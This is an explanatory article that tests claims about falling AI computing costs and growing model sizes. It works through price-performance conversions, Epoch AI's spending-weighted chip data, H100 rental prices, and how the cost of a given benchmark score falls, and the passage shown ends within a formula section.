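# Falling computing costs and growing AI model sizes: how to test the trends behind claims that AI will be everywhere

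## The claim, where it comes from, and the quantities needed to test it

An AI system such as ChatGPT produces its answers by arithmetic, using billions of multiplications and additions for each word. The price of that arithmetic and the amount a system needs affect how many people and firms can use AI. Computing has become cheaper for as long as electronic computers have existed, while AI models have grown. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. This number has roughly doubled every year since 2010, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Technology writers often argue that computing costs halve each year and that models are growing towards hundreds of trillions of parameters, so AI will soon be everywhere.

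Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI, made a version of this argument in *The AI Power Paradox* (*Foreign Affairs*, August 2023). The essay opens in 2035, with AI systems that run hospitals, operate airlines and fight each other in court. They wrote that such a world would have looked like fiction a year earlier but now seemed "nearly inevitable".

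They compared GPT-1, the first large language model (a model that reads and writes text) from the company OpenAI, which had 117 million parameters in 2018, with GPT-4, from 2023, which they put at more than a trillion. They predicted that models with tens of trillions of parameters would arrive "in the next couple of years", so by about August 2025, and that models above 100 trillion would be "viable within five years", so by August 2028. "Viable" could mean that a laboratory has built such a model once to show that it can, or that a company sells access to one at a profit, and these could happen years apart.

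Larger models alone would not put AI everywhere, but the essay also argues that models will spread because they can be copied. A trained model is a file that can leak, and Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. Midrange models already ran on computers that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour, and Bremmer and Suleyman expected them to run on smartphones too. "Once released, AI models can and will be everywhere," they wrote, and they concluded that regulating AI in some countries is of little use if others leave it unregulated. Bremmer's own summary, GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, keeps the prediction of "bigger, cheaper, and more ubiquitous" systems but omits the parameter forecasts, which were the part that readers could check.

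Neither text contains a claim that the price of computing halves every year. The hardware trend that Bremmer and Suleyman cite is Moore's law, which they describe as a doubling of computing power every two years and mention only to call it "quaint" beside the growth of AI. They also report that the amount of computation used to train the most powerful models grew tenfold a year for a decade, but that amount can grow whether or not the price of computing falls.

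### The basic terms

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 2.5 by 4.1. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, so a $2,000 chip that does 20 trillion FLOP per second delivers 10 billion FLOP per second per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reports inflation-adjusted price-performance for GPUs, the graphics chips that do much of the world's AI computation. It counts operations on numbers accurate to about seven decimal places. Newer chips often run faster on less precise numbers, so the same chip can have different price-performance figures depending on the precision used.

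Suppose a program predicts the price of a house as *a* times the floor area, plus *b* times the number of rooms, plus *c*. The program has three parameters: *a*, *b* and *c*. Training means running it on many houses with known prices and adjusting the parameters until its predictions are close. Language models learn in the same way to predict the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and three English words make about four tokens. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes of storage.

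Training compute is the total number of FLOP that this nudging takes. The largest training run that Our World in Data reported in January 2025 took 50 billion petaFLOP, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A high-end graphics card of the kind many researchers own, running at full speed, would need about 45,000 years to perform that many operations.

The parameters stay fixed after training, and running the trained model to get answers is called inference. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every question. If training costs $100 million and the model answers 10 billion questions, training adds one cent to the inference cost of each answer. A fall in the price of computing lowers both costs, but someone who downloads a finished model pays only for inference.

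A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. For example, a model might have a shared core of 20 billion parameters and 16 experts of 5 billion each, and use two experts per token. It would have 100 billion total parameters and 30 billion active ones. Running it would require enough memory for all 100 billion, but the arithmetic for each token would involve only 30 billion.

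The distinction matters for the 2023 forecasts because 100 trillion total parameters is a far easier target than 100 trillion active ones, and Bremmer and Suleyman did not specify which count they meant. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, calculated that a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips could not run a dense one-trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second for a single user. OpenAI was nevertheless able to sell GPT-4, which had more than a trillion parameters, at human reading speed for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens on older chips, because the model used only some of its parameters for each token.

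### Where the two numbers come from

The plainest statement that computing costs halve every year comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), which plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, concluded from the chart that speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, doubled every two years from 1950 to 1966, and "is now doubling every year". By 2004, in his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?*, he had extended the yearly doubling to information technologies in general.

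This is the literal claim, that the price of computing halves every twelve months. It rests on a hand-picked set of machines and describes the years around 2000, well before the chips that now run AI. Longer records show a slower pace. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reviews figures from the economist William Nordhaus, who found that computing performance per unit of cost improved by an average of 55% a year from 1940. An average over sixty years can hide faster periods, so this does not refute Kurzweil on the 1990s, but it is evidence against treating annual halving as the normal pace.

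Some similar claims are about different quantities. NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, promotes "Huang's Law", the claim that the AI performance of GPUs doubles every year, named after its chief executive Jensen Huang. It is about performance per chip and doesn't account for price, and chips have become more expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 at about 5.5 times the price, so performance per dollar has risen about 37-fold.

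Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much stronger claim in *Three Observations* (2025), that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. He means the cost of getting an answer of a certain quality, which depends on better software as well as cheaper chips. The popular claim therefore has no single origin. People repeat it as a claim about the price of computing, the speed of chips or the cost of AI's abilities, and seldom make clear which they mean.

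The forecast of 100 trillion parameters also predates Bremmer and Suleyman. In an April 2021 keynote, transcribed by Rev, Huang said model sizes were doubling every two and a half months and expected models with "100 trillion plus parameters" by 2023. An NVIDIA slide gave the same date. That August, the head of the chip company Cerebras told *Wired*, citing conversations with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. In *GPT-4*, the Algorithmic Bridge blogger admits that he spread this remark as settled fact. Altman soon denied it, but charts showing GPT-4 as far larger than GPT-3 still drew millions of views. In January 2025, after Huang's date had passed, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's records, as Our World in Data reported them, was 1.6 trillion parameters.

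### Parameters and synapses

The figure of 100 trillion is appealing partly because the human brain has roughly that many synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell signals to another. Bremmer and Suleyman called models above that size "brain scale" for this reason. Kurzweil put the number of connections in the brain at a hundred trillion, Huang put it at 125 trillion, and CDOTrends' *Nvidia Wants To Democratize AI With Trillion-Parameter Computer Intelligence* put it at about 150 trillion. These are round numbers from technologists and the trade press, and the highest is 50% above the lowest, which is too wide a range for a useful threshold.

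The comparison has some basis, because artificial neural networks borrow from biology the idea that learning means changing the strength of connections. Many parameters multiply the signal passing between units, much as a synapse's strength affects how much of a signal it passes on. Brains and artificial networks both store much of what they learn in their connections.

Parameters and synapses otherwise differ, and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed during inference. A synapse's strength changes with recent activity and as the animal learns, and its effect depends on the timing of signals and the chemicals around it. Describing one synapse well therefore takes several numbers, plus rules for how they change. That alone would mean that matching a brain takes more parameters than the brain has synapses. But many synapses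 help move muscles and regulate the body, which a language model doesn't need to do, and this lowers the estimate.

Nothing known about either system implies that ability jumps when the counts match. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves give a counterexample when they report that open-source teams had equalled GPT-3 with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Huang's description of his own version as "a very loose comparison" seems about right.

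### Converting growth rates

Some authors give growth in computing per dollar, others a fall in price, and others a doubling time. These are the same fact in different units. If price-performance grows by a fraction *g* each year, a dollar buys 1 + *g* times as much computing after one year, and a fixed amount of computing costs 1/(1 + *g*) of what it did. Three formulas follow:

- yearly fall in price = 1 − 1/(1 + *g*)
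- doubling time of price-performance in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm
- gain after *n* years = (1 + *g*)ⁿ

The doubling time of price-performance is also the halving time of the price of computing, because when a dollar buys twice as much computing, the same amount costs half as much.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. So *g* is 0.49, and the price of a fixed amount of computing falls each year to 1/1.49, or 67%, of its previous level, a drop of 33%. Reading "49% more per dollar" as "49% cheaper" would seriously overstate the drop, since a 49% fall would nearly halve the price each year.

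| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Yearly growth | Yearly fall in price | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 50% | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 59% | 37% | 102 times |
| 21 months | 49% | 33% | 54 times |
| 24 months | 41% | 29% | 32 times |
| 30 months | 32% | 24% | 16 times |

The top row is Kurzweil's annual halving, and the row at 21 months is Epoch AI's estimate. At Kurzweil's rate, a dollar buys a third more computing after one year than at Epoch AI's, and 19 times as much after ten. Statements of Moore's law also differ. Bremmer and Suleyman used 24 months, while Altman used 18 in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. After a decade, the 18-month version is ahead by a factor of three.

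Rates of change for part of a year have to be compounded, not added, to get an annual rate. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. After one quarter 53% of the cost remains, and after four quarters 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 8%, remains, which is a roughly 13-fold fall in a year.

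Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe this 13-fold yearly fall as six times faster than that of computing and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These ratios make sense only as comparisons of halving times, because dividing 13 by 54 gives less than one, which would mean that electricity had become more expensive. A 13-fold yearly fall halves the cost every 3.2 months. The implied halving time for computing is six times that, or about 19 months, which is close to the halving time that Epoch AI finds for AI chips.

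Model size grew by a factor of about 8,500 in the five years from GPT-1 to a trillion parameters. The fifth root of 8,500 is about six, so it grew about sixfold a year. Growing from one trillion to 100 trillion in five more years requires only about 2.5-fold growth a year, the fifth root of 100, so Bremmer and Suleyman's forecast assumed that growth would slow. Huang's forecast assumed no slowdown, with model size doubling every two and a half months. At that rate, models would grow from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 100 trillion in the 23 months after his speech, by March 2023.

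### Four claims that can come apart

The popular argument conflates four claims, about the price of a FLOP, the cost of a given ability, the size of the largest models and the spread of AI. Each needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

A lower price per FLOP does not make the largest models cheaper to train. Suppose the price falls by a third each year while developers use ten times as many FLOP each year to train their biggest models, the pace that Bremmer and Suleyman reported. The cost of training then grows almost sevenfold a year. The number of firms able to afford to train frontier models can therefore shrink even as computing gets cheaper.

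The cost of an ability can also fall much faster than the price of a FLOP. Researchers usually define the ability as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and then look for the cheapest model that reaches it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on frontier benchmarks drops by a factor of five to ten each year. Better hardware and economic forces explain part of this drop. Algorithmic efficiency also contributes, because a better-designed or better-trained model needs less computation for the same result, so abilities could keep getting cheaper for some time even if chip prices stopped falling. But the paper also points out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so the best performance is getting more expensive even as the cost of matching last year's best falls.

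Model size is even more loosely tied to how widely AI is used. A smaller model trained for longer on more text can outperform a larger one. AI could reach every hospital and airline even if the largest model always stayed well below 100 trillion parameters, and a company could build a 100-trillion-parameter model that hardly anyone can afford to use.

The argument concludes that AI will spread, which could mean that it will be widely available or that it will be widely used. On availability, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone may download and run) that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Use depends on more than computing costs. A hospital that wants AI to help run its wards has to connect it to patient records, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and cheaper chips don't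 make any of that easier. Altman, as Willison quotes him, connects cost to use with the claim that "lower prices lead to much more use". That claim is about how buyers respond to prices, so measurements of chips or parameters can't settle it.

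## How to measure the price of computing

The claim about the price of a FLOP is the easiest of the four to check, but FLOP are not sold by the unit, so researchers compare a chip's cost with its performance. Both numbers depend on choices that can change the answer. Government statistics are little help because official price indexes for electronics often adjust too little for chips getting faster. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the official US price index for chips and related parts fell by about 6% a year between 2000 and 2005, while the cost of processor performance, as measured by standard tests, fell by about 36% a year.

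### Which chips to count

Most of the older studies use CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary computers. Coyle and Hampton report growth rates in base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller than percentages. In percentage terms, they found that CPU computing power per dollar grew by about 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. For GPUs, it grew by about 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year after that.

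They then tried to combine CPUs and GPUs, but had no data on how much computing each did. If GPUs reached 5% of the total by 2022, the combined growth rate after 2015 was about 4% a year. If they reached half, it was 21%. A test of claims about AI should use GPUs and other AI chips, because an average dominated by CPUs would show little progress in the years when AI took off.

### Which price to use

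Dividing a chip's speed by its purchase price gives its speed per dollar, but the price of a FLOP also depends on how long the chip is used. NVIDIA's H100, the AI chip on which buyers spent the most in 2023 and 2024, cost about $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. That is $1.48 for each hour of the chip's life if the owner replaces it after two years, as Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) assumes, or 74 cents if the owner keeps it for four. These figures exclude electricity, the server and the building.

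The assumed lifetime changes the price of every chip in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the trend unless owners start to keep chips for longer or run them for more hours a day. Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, which suits an office computer, but AI data centres run their chips day and night.

Rental prices don't require these assumptions, because an hourly rate already covers electricity, buildings, staff and profit. But they also depend on demand and competition. Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's cloud prices in the UK fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a rival entered the market. A sudden improvement in chips did not cause that drop. It is therefore better to use purchase prices to study technology and rental prices to study what users pay.

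Advertised prices can be well above the prices that customers pay. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised rate across 36 listings in mid-October 2026 was $3.53 an hour, 29% more than the $2.74 transaction price from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The gap also changes, so advertised prices can misstate the trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that providers often change their advertised rates only after contract prices have moved, so a series of advertised rates lags behind the market.

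Launch prices have a similar weakness because they leave out later discounts. Our World in Data uses them for its GPU series. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell 13%, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and a series of launch prices would miss that drop.

Adjusting for inflation increases the apparent gain in computing per dollar. In constant dollars, the H100 gave 25% more computing per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, although the chip had not changed. The price cut alone would give 15%, and general inflation accounts for the rest. Across all the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, the adjustment raises the growth rate from 45% to 49% a year. Our World in Data uses consumer prices for the adjustment because no index of AI-specific prices exists and consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought.

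### Which speed to use

AI chips run much faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Among the chips in Epoch AI's 2023 study, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers raised speed about eightfold on average, and switching to 8-bit whole numbers raised it about 13-fold. The shorter numbers account for only part of this gain, because chipmakers also added special circuits, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, for multiplying large grids of numbers.

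Which chip looks like the best buy can depend on the number format. In the 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best price-performance on 32-bit numbers, but on 4-bit numbers NVIDIA's RTX 4090 was about ten times better. The format can also change the trend. Epoch AI's first GPU study cites 2019 work by Bergal in which price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.8 years for the fastest kind of 16-bit operation. Epoch AI distrusted the last figure, which came from nine data points.

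Our World in Data deals with this by using 32-bit speeds throughout, but that ignores the shorter formats now used for much AI computation. Epoch AI's 2026 study multiplies each chip's speed by the length of its numbers in bits. For example, the H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or about 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 15,800 trillion "bit-operations" a second. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers shows no gain on this measure, though one with better tensor cores does.

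Nearly all these speeds are theoretical peaks from the makers' specification sheets. In AI training, chips typically reach between 20% and 70% of their peak. If a new chip offers 50% more peak speed per dollar, but the share of the peak that its owner achieves falls from 50% to 40%, the owner gets only 20% more actual speed per dollar. This is a risk because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so chips can sit idle until data arrives.

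Timing real programs avoids relying on theoretical peak speeds, but the result depends on which programs are timed and what is measured. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of CPU computing fell by about 11% a year between 2015 and 2022 when they counted how many whole-number tasks a machine finished in a given time. When they instead measured how long a machine took to finish a single floating-point task, the cost rose by about 15% a year.

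### The best chip or the average purchase

The best-value chip can provide much more computing per dollar than most buyers get. Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip designed for its own data centres, offers about 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, by Epoch AI's estimate. The average for all AI chips sold at the end of 2025 was 1.4 trillion. Part of the gap arises because buyers spend most of their money on NVIDIA's chips, which carry high profit margins. The method also contributes, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at what customers pay NVIDIA.

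Chips that offer little computing per dollar can still sell well. NVIDIA's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, gives only about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100, yet buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025.

The two approaches also give different trends. In Epoch AI's first GPU study, the price-performance of the best GPU in each month doubled every 2.95 years, compared with 2.46 years for GPUs in general. An average weighted by spending can rise even when no chip improves, because buyers move from older chips to newer ones. It can also stay flat for a year while much better chips are on sale in small numbers. The average is the more relevant measure of how cheap AI computing has become in practice.

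### The record before 2023

Growth varied widely around Nordhaus's average of 55% a year since 1940. AI Impacts reports that he found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and about 80% a year from 1980 until he wrote in 2001. At 80%, the price of computing halves about every 14 months, so Kurzweil's 2001 claim of a yearly doubling was only slightly too fast for its time.

AI Impacts compared his series with three others. For simple instructions, which are mostly operations on whole numbers, the long-run estimates agree fairly well on a tenfold gain every five to six years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the estimates draw on the same older dataset. For floating-point operations, AI Impacts settled on a tenfold gain every 7.7 years, or about 35% a year. It also found a slowdown between about 2011 and 2017, when the cheapest hardware improved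 at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year.

Epoch AI's first GPU study, from 2022, covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and measured their speed on 32-bit numbers. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 3.1 years, so the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI also suspected that the faster doubling reflected laboratories moving to better GPUs over time. It concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible for the period.

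The 2023 study, which used data up to that year, gave similar figures of 2.1 years for AI chips and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Both studies fitted a line through individual chip models, so a chip that hardly anyone bought counted as much as a bestseller.

### Epoch AI's 2026 study

The most relevant evidence on the price of AI computing is Epoch AI's 2026 study, which weights chips by how much people spent on them. It covers 24 chips over the 12 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. NVIDIA and AMD each made seven of the chips, Google made six, Huawei made two, and Amazon and the Chinese company Cambricon made one each. For each quarter, the formula is:

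performance per dollar = sum of (speed of each chip × number sold) ÷ sum of (price of each chip × number sold)

Speed means peak bit-operations per second, and prices are in 2025 dollars. Suppose someone buys one old chip with a speed of 10 for $10,000 and one new chip with a speed of 60 for $30,000. Together the chips have a speed of 70 and cost $40,000, which is a speed of 1.75 per $1,000. The old chip gives 1 per $1,000 and the new one gives 2. The average is closer to 2 because three quarters of the money paid for the new chip.

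Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the 12 quarterly figures and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.3 to 1.4 years and a yearly price fall of 26% to 40%. For the price to halve every year, performance per dollar would have to grow 100% a year, which is far outside the interval.

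A reader can check this without fitting anything. The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. That is a 2.5-fold gain in 2.75 years:

- yearly growth between the endpoints = 2.5^(1/2.75) − 1 ≈ 40%
- gain that annual halving of the price would have needed = 2^2.75 ≈ 6.7-fold

Using only the first and last quarters gives 40%, while fitting a line to all 12 quarters gives 49%. The fitted line is steeper because the first quarter of 2023 was slightly better than the three quarters after it, and the gains had nearly stopped by the last quarter of 2025. Neither figure is wrong, but the fitted one depends less on the first and last quarters.

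Neither describes a typical year, because growth was very uneven. It was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling each year when buyers switched from NVIDIA's H100 and the similar H200 to its next generation, Blackwell. Chips bought in 2024 were on average 23% better per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better than those bought in 2024. The averages and shares in this table follow from Epoch AI's quarterly spending estimates.

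| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share of spending on Blackwell (GB200 and GB300) | Total spending (billions of 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 48% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Q3 2023 | 0.87 | 70% | 0% | 11.9 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 71% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 21% | 47% | 42.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 7% | 72% | 50.9 |
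| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 1% | 79% | 60.1 |

From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the average rose 2.2-fold, so the price of AI computing halved in that year. In late 2025, real data could therefore have supported a claim that the price halves every year, but the claim would have extended the fastest part of a cycle. Someone looking at the data in mid-2024 could have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

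This unevenness is also a reason to doubt the estimate's precision. The three years include only one large change of chip generation, and neighbouring quarters share most of the same chips, so the 12 data points hold much less information than 12 independent measurements would. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 36% to 66%. The study also uses a single price for each chip except the H100, and it leaves out the price of the rest of the server.

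Over the nine years from the P100 (2016) to the GB300 (2025), the gain was 37-fold. The ninth root of 37 is 1.49, so this longer comparison also gives 49% a year. The exact match is partly luck, since another pair of chips would give a different number, but this comparison spans several chip generations, so the timing of any one switch between them matters less.

The studies are consistent with either a modest acceleration in progress or none. The doubling time was 2.1 to 2.5 years in the earlier studies and is 1.7 years now, but Epoch AI changed the number format, the set of chips and the weighting as well as the period, and the interval for AI chips in the earlier work overlaps with the new one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 49% a year, based on sales data that stop at the end of 2025.

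### Huang's law and lower precision

Huang originally claimed a "25x improvement every 5 years", which means a doubling about every 13 months. Epoch AI compared Huang's law with its own data in its first GPU study and called it "strongly overstated". GPU speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, or about 4.5-fold in five years rather than 25-fold.

Huang's law looks much better when the measure includes tensor cores and shorter numbers. Measured in bit-operations, the speed of NVIDIA's leading chips rose 200-fold from the P100 to the GB300. That is a doubling every 14 months, or growth of about 80% a year. Their price, after inflation, grew by about 21% a year, so speed per dollar grew by about 49% a year (1.80 / 1.21 = 1.49). Huang's law is roughly right about the speed of a chip, but accounting for the higher price removes over a third of the yearly growth.

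A change of number format can also look like a fall in price. The H100 does about 15 times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, and about 30 times as many on 8-bit numbers. A seller who once advertised 32-bit speed and now advertises 8-bit speed can report a 30-fold gain on the same chip. If the chip's price has not changed, computing appears to have become 30 times cheaper, a drop that would take about five years if the price of computing halved every year.

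The saving is real for anyone whose model works just as well with the shorter numbers, and researchers have found that many models do. But someone who was already using 8-bit numbers gains nothing, and someone who needs more precision can't use the faster format at all. Training often needs higher precision than inference, so the same chip can bring a large saving for inference but a small one for training. The gain is also hard to repeat, because chipmakers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit. A trend line that includes these steps will be too steep if it is extended past them.

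### What it cost to rent a chip in 2025 and 2026

The price of renting an H100 fell for more than two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history with two useful series. The first is the price range of the middle half of one-year contracts. The second is a composite index that combines these contract prices with rates from cloud companies and online marketplaces.

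| Period | One-year contract, dollars per hour | Composite index, dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| July 2025 | 1.70–2.00 | 2.79 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | not available |

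The midpoint of the contract range for renting an H100 fell from about $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or roughly 21% a year. An H100 never gets faster, so its rent has to fall for it to compete with newer chips. If those chips give 49% more computing per dollar each year and their owners pass the whole gain on to renters, the rent of an H100 should fall by a third each year. It fell more slowly than that even before the market turned.

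By March 2026 the typical one-year contract had risen to $2.35, 38% more than in October, so a dollar of rent bought 28% less computing on the same chip. The composite index hardly moved. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips, which customers rent without a contract, usually hold prices fixed for long periods and let the chips sell out. On-demand H100s were sold out from February. When chips are sold out, the listed price gives little idea of what computing costs, because nobody can rent at that price.

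SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to a jump in demand, especially from AI agents that work through long tasks and from companies running open-weight models. More expensive memory also pushed up the price of servers, so some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years before. If the price of computing had halved every year, they would have paid a quarter of that rate after two years, or an eighth after three.

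GPU rental prices were still high in the autumn. The neocloud transaction price of $2.74 in October is not strictly comparable with the one-year contract prices, but it is well above their low point. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported on 30 November that GPU rents had risen over the year while the price of AI tokens had plunged. Token prices fell partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so what customers pay for AI can fall even while chip rents rise.

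Rents may be starting to fall again. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. This doesn't contradict Phillips, since rents can drop for a few weeks and still be higher than at the start of the year. They could also fall further. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives modelled rates of $1.17 an hour for the largest cloud companies, $1.55 for neoclouds and $1.78 for retail customers, all far below the October transaction price. If rents returned to those levels, computing would become much cheaper for renters within months, without any improvement in the chips.

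## How to measure the cost of a given level of AI ability

Chip prices and rents matter most to the companies that run AI models. Their customers pay for answers, which also get cheaper when a newer model needs less computing to answer the same question equally well. Researchers measure this fall in price by tracking the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score.

### Following the cheapest model

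Suppose the chosen level is 60% on a science test. In January, the only model that reaches it costs $1.00 per question. In April, another model scores 65% for 40 cents. A model released in July costs 5 cents but scores only 58%, so the lowest price for reaching 60% stays at 40 cents. In October, another model scores 61% for 10 cents. The price of a 60% score has fallen tenfold in nine months. Using only the first and last prices, that is a 22-fold fall per year. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the lowest prices in all four months gives a 16-fold fall per year.

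The cost of answering a question is the number of tokens the model reads and writes, multiplied by the price per token. A reasoning model can therefore cost less per token than an older model but more per question, because it writes out long reasoning before it answers.

Gundlach and colleagues took token counts from Epoch AI's records of its own tests. They took token prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and used the lowest price on offer for each model. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They did not pick one score to follow, but fitted an equation to all the scores at once:

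ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *c* × *t*

Here *s* is the score as a fraction, *t* is the date in years, and *c* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for models with the same score. If *c* is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The term with *s* stretches the scale near the top, because going from 90% to 95% is usually harder than going from 50% to 55%.

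The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 prices and its interval includes a price rise. When every model is included, the GPQA Diamond estimate drops to 3.8-fold a year.

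These rates are far below the 10- to 1,000-fold yearly falls found in an earlier Epoch AI study. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to that study's use of prices per token, which don't account for answers getting longer. The earlier study also covered the first months of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had far fewer models per benchmark.

### Epoch AI's 13-fold figure

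Roodman and Bye also tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score, and report that it fell 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The fall was slowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. The detailed data cover about three years, but coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

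In their most striking example, the price fell much faster than average. At the end of January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold, to roughly two thirds of a cent.

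Part of the difference is that the price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the slowdown is spread evenly over the two years, a newly reached score gets about 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months. The price in the GPQA example fell five times as much as that, so it is a poor guide to the price of the next ability.

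Because of the slowdown, anyone who applies the 13-fold average to an ability that is already two years old will expect its cost to fall much faster than the data support.

### The 280-fold figure

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* contains another widely quoted number. It tracks the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a general knowledge test called MMLU. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or more than 280-fold. The report describes this as taking about 18 months, but the dates are 23 months apart, and the difference matters once the figure becomes an annual rate:

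- over 18 months: 280^(12/18) ≈ 43-fold a year
- over 23 months: 280^(12/23) ≈ 19-fold a year

The corrected rate of 19-fold is not far from Epoch AI's 13-fold. But it compares only two prices for one ability level, so it has no error range, and a different starting model could have given a very different answer. It also uses prices per token.

### What makes the price fall

The price of an answer is the product of four quantities:

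price of an answer = tokens per answer × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × (price ÷ cost)

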